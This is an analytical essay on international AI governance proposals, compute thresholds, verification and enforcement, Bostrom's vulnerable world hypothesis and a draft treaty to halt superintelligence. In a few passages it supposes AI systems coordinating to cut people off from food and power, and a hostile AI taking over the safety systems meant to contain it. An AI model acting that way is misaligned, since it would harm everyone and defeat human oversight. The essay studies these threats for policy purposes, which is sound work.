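# Could a global AI regulation regime make AI safe, and what would it leave unaddressed?

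## What a global AI regime is, and three meanings of "safe"

An international regime is the set of rules, bodies, inspections and penalties by which states jointly govern something. It can rest on more than one document. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the nuclear regime grew out of separate agreements. A 1956 statute established the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, limits who may own nuclear weapons. The START treaty of 1991 cut the American and Soviet arsenals.

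Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed several regimes of this kind for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They worry about misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm, and about loss of control, where AI systems pursue aims that people did not intend and can no longer correct. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and identified three reasons for acting internationally: the supply chain for AI chips is global, so checking compliance takes cooperation; harm from an AI system can cross borders; and states that compete without an agreement have a motive to neglect safety.

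No global AI regulation regime exists. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, notes that there is no single global institution for safer AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes efforts towards an agreement as still at a very early stage.

### What a regime has to settle

Any proposal has to settle five things: scope, obligations, verification, enforcement and exit.

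Most proposals set their scope by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and regulate models above a set amount. More compute has tended to yield more capable models, and compute comes from chips, which inspectors can find and count. Scholefield and colleagues record treaty proposals with thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, while the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models with "systemic risk". Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because better algorithms achieve the same performance with less compute. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite a tenfold fall every two years in the compute needed for a given level of performance. If algorithms accounted for all of that fall, a limit fixed at 10²⁵ would in four years allow a model that would take 10²⁷ to train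 today. For much the same reason, Finke expects that a compute cap would not by itself pause AI development.

Most proposals would require developers above the threshold to undergo evaluations (tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks) and audits of their security and management. The tests are immature, and the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that examines frontier models, has said that they cannot currently certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also describe a dispute over who has to prove what. Luca Righetti wants tests whose bad results would clearly justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with AI help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, though they concede that the ideal version, in which a developer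 shows how its system reaches conclusions, is not currently possible.

Verification is how parties check that the others comply. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible method, followed by remote sensing of data centres, on-site inspection, and monitoring devices inside the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes, with cautious optimism, that each method is inadequate alone but a combination could work, given the political will. Distributed training, which spreads one training run over many sites, could make verification much harder.

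Enforcement options include sanctions, referral to the UN Security Council, a ban on trading AI products with non-members, and a scheme in which states hold keys that let them shut down each other's AI infrastructure. Finke plans for the case where nobody holds such keys. The great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Exit has received the least attention, although governments will surely look at it before they sign. Finke reviewed eight earlier arrangements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that states the conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. They mostly cover how one dissatisfied member leaves. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, let a party withdraw over "extraordinary events", and the United States did so in 2002. A treaty can also omit an exit clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties then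 allows withdrawal only if all parties consent, the parties meant to allow it, or the nature of the treaty implies it, with a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the compute limit. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could leave early with four months' notice. The notice period is four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, and a member that sees an outsider catching up would want to be free of the agreement before the outsider is ready. A draft treaty for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has no end date, requires twelve months' notice, and obliges the departing state to help certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI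 afterwards. The choice between these terms depends on whether one fears an outsider overtaking the members more than a member leaving and starting a race.

### Four designs

Ho and colleagues describe four institutional models, and the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* sorts the literature into seven categories. To answer a question about safety, it is enough to separate the proposals by how they would affect the building of powerful AI.

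A halt would forbid the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk, describes a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict research, with penalties as severe as destroying infrastructure. The treaty is partly meant to give safety methods time to mature.

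Licensing lets developers continue their work if they meet common standards. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty of this sort, in which national AI safety institutes audit each model above a compute threshold and governments must pause any model whose risk the institutes judge unacceptable. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a version in which each country approves frontier models before release, an international agency harmonises and monitors the national systems, and a separate agreement controls the spread of advanced chips.

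A joint laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European particle-physics laboratory, moves the riskiest work into one shared institution. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* defines it as a project, sponsored and actually overseen by several governments, to build human-level AI and then superintelligence. It mainly considers a coalition of democracies, so the project need not be global. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the bottleneck is enforcement and political will rather than research, and that states should first agree on red lines and then set up an inspectorate.

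An information-sharing regime doesn't prohibit anything. Ho and colleagues' Commission on Frontier AI would resemble the UN's climate panel, in that experts from many countries would establish the risks and opportunities and governments would decide for themselves how to respond. Some people favour loose arrangements because they think binding ones aren't achievable for now.

A treaty can combine these designs. Tolga Bilge's treaty text provides for a joint laboratory for models above 10²³ FLOP and bans models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

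### One well-behaved model

*Model safety* means that a particular AI system does not cause serious harm. For example, a careful laboratory might train a very capable model that refuses to help with weapons, follows its instructions, and lets its operators correct it or switch it off. Much technical research, known as alignment, tries to achieve model safety by making a system's aims match what people intend.

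In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight argues that building one safe AI does not stop others from building unsafe ones. Suppose superhuman AI is dangerous by default but can be made safe with enough care. One person takes that care and builds a harmless AI. Another admires it and builds one too, but does the job sloppily, and the second AI kills everyone. Someone therefore still has to make sure that no one, anywhere, ever builds an unsafe AI.

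A global AI regime aims at this further condition, *technology safety*, in which no one anywhere builds or uses AI in a way that causes catastrophe. The methods dynomight lists for achieving it (regulation, secrecy, control of hardware, worldwide surveillance) have little to do with the technical problem of alignment, and may be harder than solving that problem.

Society could instead try to limit the damage. Dynomight considers this approach in a hypothetical world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials. If people there were spread out at the average density of the continental United States, only about 1,200 of them would be within the 3 km heavy-damage radius of the largest American warhead, but they would have to give up cities. The approach looks worse against AI, because a clever adversary can work around the defense. If humanity were divided into sealed cells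 to stop a plague, the AI could design a plague that birds carry.

The more tempting solution is to build a guardian, a safe AI that also protects everyone from unsafe ones. dynomight argues that this conflicts with many of the methods for making AI safe. An AI with limited capabilities loses to one without limits, and an AI that only answers questions can't stop one that acts. If making the guardian safe makes it even slightly less effective, it needs either an unassailable head start or orders to stop everyone else from building AI, by whatever means necessary.

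*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, a forum post, starts from the same premise and reaches the conclusion in its title. A commenter objected that even one aligned AI could make the world much safer by helping to detect and prevent dangerous ones. The author replied that forcing people not to build AI is legally a job for states, so the helpful AI would be an instrument of regulation. That seems right about prevention, but it leaves open whether defensive AI could beat a dangerous system already at large. The author considers that a separate hope and doubts it.

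If the regime succeeds, the careful laboratory's model behaves well, and so does every other model, because inspectors would have stopped it otherwise. But a group could still release a pathogen it engineered without AI, or two nuclear powers could go to war over a border. *System safety* means that the wider society, with all its technologies, rivalries and institutions, is not heading for catastrophe by any route. It includes technology safety, since AI is one of the routes. Technology safety is possible even if some models behave badly, provided the harm they do stays short of catastrophe.

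Most designs for a regime aim only at technology safety. Scholefield and colleagues, for example, explicitly exclude systemic risks, such as those to the labour market, the environment and global equality, because the proposals they review do not directly apply to those risks. Finke and Ho and colleagues are partial exceptions. Finke would require the conditions for relaxing a compute limit to address "catastrophic societal developments" as well as rogue AI and misuse, and Ho and colleagues count managing geopolitical risk among the aims of international institutions.

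### Accident, misuse and structure

Whether a regime can address a danger depends partly on how the danger arises. People commonly divide AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division covers only the last step in the causal chain, such as an engineer's mistake or a person's intent to harm. They added structural risk, which is harm that comes from how a technology changes incentives and power, with no single accident or wrongdoer. Their historical example is the European railways before 1914. The trains worked as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, which on one much-debated reading helped to bring on the First World War.

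Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example from AI concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state that feared for its deterrent would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its intentions were defensive. The war that followed might not involve AI. They leave open how plausible this is. The case is hard to place among the three levels because it could count as a failure of technology safety or of system safety. Rules about dangerous models would treat the tracking software as harmless, but rules about military uses of AI might restrict it.

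Structural pressures can also contribute to accidents. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected her in time to brake, though commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, when the company's chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The crash was an accident by the usual definition, but better engineers alone might not have prevented it.

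The categories overlap. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligence between accident and misuse, because a builder who skips precautions intends no harm, yet "accident" sounds too innocent. Another replies that calling something an accident doesn't excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. The label matters less for judging a regime than whose behaviour would have to change. Changing one person's or one company's behaviour barely changes a structural risk.

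Safety engineers reached a similar view by a different route. Nancy Leveson of MIT, who studies accidents in aviation, medicine and other complex systems, wrote in *Engineering a Safer World* that "Safety is a system property, not a component property" (quoted in *System safety engineering*, 2014). Leveson's more recent paper, *Safety-III* (2026), defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses and uses the example of a gun to distinguish it from reliability. Firing a reliable gun in an empty desert is safe if the shooter points it away from himself, but firing the same equally reliable gun in a crowded shopping mall is not. Parts that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. A hospital laboratory may analyse a sample correctly and the physician may be competent, but the patient can still come to harm if the result is lost between them.

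Leveson's remedy is to control both the components and their interactions, and it includes licensing and regulation. But her approach assumes that someone has the authority to redesign the whole system, as regulators and manufacturers have together done for air travel. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that no overarching legitimate authority exists to do this among states. So her principle can describe where danger comes from in a whole civilisation, but it is much less reliable as a method for removing that danger.

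### The two questions

Could a global regime deliver technology safety? And if it did, how close would the world be to system safety?

Doubts that a global regime could make AI safe are easy to find. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that international norms need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor compliance and political means to punish violations, and that even these don't guarantee success. Such doubts tend to crowd out the question of what a regime would leave unaddressed, because any remaining danger looks like another sign of a weak treaty. To keep the two questions separate, we can assume that the states that matter have joined and stay in, inspectors catch cheats, and penalties deter violations, and then ask which dangers remain.

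"As designed" means something different for each kind of regime. If a halt works, no one trains a superintelligence, but existing AI stays in use. Finke expects that people would remain free to deploy systems at least as powerful as today's. Far more capable AI spreads through armies, firms and governments if licensing works, and every copy has passed its audit.

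## The argument that rules for one technology are not enough

Even a regime that worked as designed might not protect civilisation for long, because research would keep producing other dangerous technologies and the world would be little better prepared for them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The scientist Michael Nielsen has since applied it to superintelligence, with a different emphasis and remedy.

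### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a beneficial technology, a grey one brings both benefits and harms, and a black one by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. No one has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

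He illustrates the danger with nuclear weapons. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to build. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, much as in dynomight's world of household bombs. A government could close its physics departments, but some of the expelled students would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would discover the method. It could ban glass, but pieces would lie around for years. Among billions of people, a few hundred would each destroy a city, out of hatred, for extortion or to see what happens.

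The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half that share of the population. Bostrom sets the bar below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic countermeasures, and he thinks losses on this scale could justify them.

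The "semi-anarchic default condition" is his name for the present world order, which has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where states see their vital security interests at stake.
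- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate a world like this.

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few malicious people are enough | "Easy nukes": bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
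| 2a | A few powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first with nuclear weapons escapes retaliation |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people would go ahead even if they coordinated well | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment converts the Earth into strange matter |

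A weapon that is destructive enough can threaten civilisation even if it is not very easy to make. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same amount of work could produce a pathogen that kills billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

The first-strike and warming examples don't require any malice. A government may strike first because it fears an attack, and drivers add to warming just by commuting to work. Bostrom groups a race to superintelligence with the first strike, since the leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. A global AI regime would remove that incentive for AI but leave similar incentives in place for other technologies.

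### Why one ban leaves the danger in place

None of the three features of the semi-anarchic condition depends on a particular invention. If an AI regime worked, states would have learned to cooperate on one technology, but the police would still miss small groups, governments would still have no general way to settle disputes over vital interests, and the apocalyptic residual would still exist. The regime might make the next agreement easier, because the inspectors, the diplomats and some of the trust would already be in place. But states would still have to negotiate that agreement, and Bostrom points out that hold-outs can delay such agreements for decades.

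Stopping all research would work in principle, but Bostrom considers it hardly realistic. If it succeeded, he thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, governments could discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, which might make bomb material easier to produce. This approach delays the danger but doesn't remove it where attack remains easier than defence.

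Most proposals for AI regimes rely on restricting materials, in this case chips and the compute they provide. Bostrom thinks such restrictions work well against some threats but fail where the ingredients are everywhere. At present, the chips needed for a frontier model are hard to get, more like enriched uranium than glass. As algorithms improve and the same performance takes less compute, the necessary chips will become easier to get and harder to restrict.

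Bostrom estimates that changing people's motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows how many people in the residual it would take to devastate civilisation with a future technology. The number could be one or many thousands, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual therefore helps only if the required number lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, the chance that the number falls in that range is roughly 5 to 10%.

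### Bostrom's remedy and its price

Bostrom concludes that a general defence against black balls would need both preventive policing and global governance, far beyond anything that exists now.

Preventive policing would have to intercept anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction. Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag", his deliberately Orwellian name for a device worn around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings in real time and pass suspicious ones to an officer, who could question the wearer or send a police unit. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. Global governance would have to make every state comply, even when doing so went against its vital interests. Some dangers require both preventive policing and global governance, because if one person could start a pandemic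 that killed billions, a single state that declined to watch its citizens would put everyone at risk.

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance on this scale could help a despot survive a rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views, and that people who knew they were always on record might become guarded and bland. A world government could fall to a pernicious ideology or a special interest, and no rival state would be left to show that a better way exists. Keeping the surveillance system on standby would reduce the intrusion but create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He claims only that the hypothesis gives a reason for the remedy, to be weighed against the reasons on the other side, not that the remedy is desirable overall. He suggests starting with partial measures such as closer monitoring of biological laboratories.

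In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that surveillance may create the people it is supposed to catch. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, so creeping surveillance would enlarge the group and seem to justify still more surveillance. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković calls for more research. Bostrom's arithmetic also limits the objection. If halving the residual removes only 5 or 10% of the risk, doubling it should add a similar amount, and effective policing could outweigh that. For the same reason, the deradicalisation that Ćirković recommends instead probably wouldn't reduce the risk much.

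A more serious difficulty is that a government with the power to prevent catastrophe might not use it to do so. Bostrom calls the first-strike problem "trivial" under effective global governance, because the world authority would forbid states to use the technology destructively. This assumes that the authority is able and willing to protect everyone. Many governments have had more than enough power to protect their own citizens and have used it to harm them.

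### Nielsen's version: make the surroundings safe

Nielsen, who works at the Astera Institute, wrote a book on neural networks and took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, but declined further involvement. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies so cheap and easy to make that almost anyone could use them to end humanity. The idea is more extreme than Bostrom's black ball, which can be expensive and difficult to make.

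Nielsen's main premise is that a deep understanding of reality is inherently dual use, meaning that it serves both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, and it also led to nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks that people could not have had the benefits without the danger. In biology, someone who learns to control how a virus spreads can often use that knowledge to increase or reduce the spread. He admits that this idea of gradual control fits nuclear weapons badly, because a chain reaction starts abruptly, and that whether understanding brings more good than harm overall is an empirical question.

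If Nielsen is right, aligning AI systems cannot by itself make the world safe. A superintelligence that obeyed its user perfectly would still be dangerous in the hands of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that attacked people with nerve gas in the 1990s. Armies, companies and enthusiasts could also still build unsafe models of their own, as dynomight argues. Nielsen is most concerned with how much destructive power AI confers, whether people or the AI wield it, which makes loss of control a special case of a broader danger.

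He finds it plausible that AI will go rogue. His complaint is that people who find it implausible dismiss the whole danger, while many who take it seriously work on alignment, which makes AI more attractive to customers. He calls this work "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it to help them sell, and he argues that it hastens the arrival of more powerful systems.

Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, compares the remedy with fire safety. Societies regulate building materials, write fire codes, and set up systems to detect and respond to fires, rather than putting guardrails on matches. By Nielsen's figures, the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014, about five times the $55 billion it lost to fire. Together these came to about 1.9% of GDP. He wants a similar effort to secure the world around AI. Like Leveson, he holds that safety is a property of a system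 in a particular environment.

This could be expensive. Protection against fire cost about 1.6% of GDP, so a danger that required ten times as much spending would cost about 16%. Fire also leaves a fair amount of room for error, since it usually destroys one building or district at a time, and people had millennia to learn from it. Rules about the source do some good. A safety match lights only against the strip on its box, which prevents some accidents but doesn't stop an arsonist.

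Securing the surroundings would also require surveillance, as fire safety and nuclear safety do. Nielsen wants technology or the laws of nature to limit what the watchers can do, because a trusted authority is a single point of failure. Cryptographers are working on methods of this kind, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA while the data stay encrypted. Nielsen concedes that nobody yet knows how to do this in general, and that no convincing overall programme exists. He considers AI governance and a pause or slowdown worth working on, but only a small part of the task.

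### Evidence for the hypothesis

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis is difficult to refute because it predicts only that dangerous capabilities will arrive at some point, so no number of safe years would disprove it. A catastrophe could confirm it, but by then the confirmation would come too late to be useful.

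Nielsen thinks the hypothesis is likely true, while an acquaintance he greatly respects thinks it extremely unlikely. They exchanged detailed emails, but neither could prove his case. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, suspects that much of the disagreement comes from training, because physicists and chemists have a sense, which most economists lack, of how much lies hidden in matter. But experts can be wrong too. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

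Detailed evidence is also scarce for reasons unrelated to whether the danger is real. If a person can describe a route to extinction, nobody needs a superintelligence to find it. A convincing warning would lead people to prevent the disaster, and a detailed one might help someone cause it.

*Which Future?* treats the world's vulnerability as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. Nielsen believes that bioengineering now lets smaller groups cause world-changing destruction with far fewer resources.

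This version is easier to defend, and it is enough to show that AI rules are incomplete. Nuclear arsenals already exist, so a catastrophe would still be possible under a perfect AI regime. Only Bostrom's remedies, such as worldwide surveillance, depend on the full hypothesis. Doubting that the urn contains a black ball is therefore a good reason to reject those remedies, but not to think that AI rules would make civilisation safe.

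### Can people choose what to invent?

Ćirković also criticizes the urn metaphor. He argues that real technologies develop from earlier ones through many steps of testing and improvement, so random draws don't describe them well, though they may suit a thought experiment. Researchers could therefore map technologies in advance, as strategy games do with a "tech tree", identify the black balls and avoid developing them. Bostrom thinks giving up technology in general is unpromising. Ćirković replies that repairing a car in general looks unpromising too, but a mechanic can do it because he knows what the parts do and which tend to fail. Ćirković points to forecasting methods that combine patent analysis, expert surveys and simulations, but accepts that a comprehensive map is a long way off.

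Bostrom anticipates part of this, allowing that the balls may have textures that hint at their colour and that drawing one may pull others out with it. Nielsen goes further and expects that humanity will never invent most possible technologies, so institutions have real influence over which ones appear.

If people can spot dangerous inventions early and avoid them one at a time, then a series of separate regimes might be enough, with the AI regime as one of them. But a list of dangerous inventions would also help anyone who wanted to build one, and Bostrom warns that assessing risks can spread dangerous information. Foresight doesn't guarantee restraint either. Szilard saw the danger of nuclear weapons twelve years before Hiroshima, persuaded some colleagues not to publish and, with Einstein, warned President Roosevelt. The American government responded by building the bomb. Avoiding a dangerous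 invention requires restraint from every state capable of making it, which brings back the coordination problem that Bostrom started from.

### A limit on AI as a brake on other dangers

Nielsen wrote in 2024 that if superintelligence were not on the horizon, he would probably leave his wider worry about technology to future generations, because people have coped surprisingly well so far. He is alarmed that superintelligence could discover unknown threats ten or a hundred times faster. If so, a treaty that stopped superintelligence would also slow the discovery of new weapons, new pathogens and things that nobody has thought of yet, even without any rules on those subjects.

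How much an AI regime reduced the risks from other technologies would depend on its design. A halt would prevent the AI that could speed up research the most, although existing AI would remain, and Nielsen already sees very early signs that AI may speed up science. Licensing would provide much less of this benefit, because a licensed model could behave impeccably and still speed up research of every kind, including research with dangerous by-products. Regulators could require models to refuse work that outpaces society's defences, but they would first need something like Ćirković's map to identify that work.

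The benefit of banning superintelligence also depends on how much intelligence alone can speed up research. If scientists mostly have to wait for experiments and slow observations, superintelligence would accelerate discovery less, so a ban would prevent less. Nielsen expects that superintelligence would remove many of today's bottlenecks and that new ones would appear.

A halt would also slow protective technologies. Some critics of the vulnerable world hypothesis think that dangerous inventions generally have remedies, and that faster research shortens the wait for them. But protection also depends on how quickly governments put those remedies in place. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous invention appears every 50 years, its technical remedy follows 20 years later, and governments need another 10 years to put the remedy in place. The world is then exposed to each danger for 30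 years. If AI makes research ten times faster but governments no faster, a dangerous invention appears every 5 years, its remedy follows 2 years later, and the exposure to each danger falls to 12 years.

So far acceleration looks safer. But governments now receive a new ten-year task every five years. Acceleration is still safer if they can handle several tasks at once, but if they can handle only one at a time, the backlog grows without limit. Nielsen observes that society's defences often move at the speed of institutional change, which favours slowing down. However, governments do deal with many problems in parallel, so the case for a halt depends partly on how many they can manage.

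### Adapting as dangers appear

The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that "For progress there is no cure", and recommended patience, flexibility and intelligence instead of a general remedy. Sceptics similarly argue about AI that societies allow innovation and deal with problems as they arise, as they did with the ozone layer and, up to a point, with nuclear weapons. Nielsen calls this the best sceptical response. He grants that for every failure such as asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems people largely overcame. Someone in 5000 BCE who imagined a world in which each person had a thousand times as much destructive power would have thought general ruin was certain, because they would not have foreseen the rule of law or the separation of powers.

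People adapt best when failures show up quickly and hurt those responsible. A plane crash costs the airline dearly, for example, and Nielsen reports that deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. The harm from asbestos took much longer to become clear, and polluters don't pay for the air they spoil. Nielsen expects many of the dangers from superintelligence to be more like these, hidden for a long time and not attributable to anyone in particular.

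Bostrom worries mainly about timing. A surveillance system takes years to build and a treaty may take decades to negotiate, while a dangerous method could spread online in hours or days. Even a danger that everyone recognises may not produce agreement. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Past success is good evidence that people can handle dangers that leave them time to respond, but nobody has yet had to learn from a first failure that killed billions.

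### Takeover without a new invention

Another objection is that AI could take over without inventing anything. If fairly ordinary robots and software ran farms, power grids and transport, the AI systems in charge of them could act together to cut people off from food and electricity. Nielsen would presumably count the AI itself as the dangerous technology, but he concedes that the first superintelligence will probably be too expensive to be a recipe for ruin in his sense, though he expects cheaper ones to follow. Bostrom's definition of a black ball avoids this difficulty because it includes expensive technologies.

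The objection is stronger against the comparison with fire, because a superintelligence, unlike a fire, could learn how sprinklers work and might also be operating them. Safer surroundings may be enough against a pathogen or a human terrorist, but they would not be enough against a hostile AI that already controls them. To prevent that situation, people would have needed rules about which systems to build and what to put them in charge of.

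Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, raised the possibility that a single superintelligence comes to dominate the world. Alignment would then really be the goal, because that system's aims would decide what happens next. An aligned system could provide the global governance that Bostrom thinks is missing, and a misaligned one could make the other dangers irrelevant. Nielsen answers that alignment is still a subsidiary goal, and that companies are likely to supply plenty of it. That is a reason for an individual researcher to work on something else, but it doesn't answer Byrnes, because in his scenario the outcome for AI also determines what happens with every other technology.

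## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed plan for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI, a research organisation in Berkeley, has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. The paper sets out a treaty in fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. States would stop developing more capable general-purpose AI, potentially for decades, but people could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues believed the plan was technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but accepted that governments did not yet have the will to do so.

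### Who decides, and what they forbid

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would decide by consensus, so either government could block a decision. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would coordinate inspections and update the technical rules. The body's Director-General could change a limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

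The main limits apply to training:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance, opens its code and data to supervised inspection, and waits for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |

Training runs in the middle band may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can examine the model during training and order a pause. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. The technical body can make exceptions, such as for self-driving cars and medical technology.

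The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and would have been illegal. The largest training runs have now likely passed 10²⁶, a hundred times the limit, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for agreements, and only three others set a ban by total training compute, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues chose a lower limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set it below the level they expect to be dangerous, with some room for better algorithms. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what its members already had, and they scrapped dozens of large warships to comply.

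### Finding the chips

The draft measures hardware in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private owners. Running efficiently, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with unmonitored hardware could therefore easily reach the middle band, but reaching the banned one would be impractical.

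New chips are fairly easy to follow because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to its data centre. Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. The treaty text gives states 120 days to declare every group above the limit, but the timetable in the appendix gives them until the second year to declare the smallest ones.

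Once inspectors have found the chips, they must check what the chips are doing. With 2025 algorithms, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so linking chips with slow cables would prevent large-scale training while still allowing finished models to run. Monitoring devices inside the chips would be less intrusive, but secure versions may take two to five years to develop. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.

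Any member can ask for an inspection of a suspicious site. If the council approves the request by consensus, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The draft partly makes up for this with other checks. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments, their intelligence services carry out their own investigations, and whistleblowers and their families receive asylum.

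Enforcement begins with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, a member that has credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence may sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. These "Protective Actions" may target members and non-members, including states that have left the treaty. The other members promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression, and the council reviews it afterwards. Such a threat could deter a small country. Between the United States and China, it would carry a risk of nuclear war, and each would know that the other was reluctant to take that risk.

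### Why the ban extends to research

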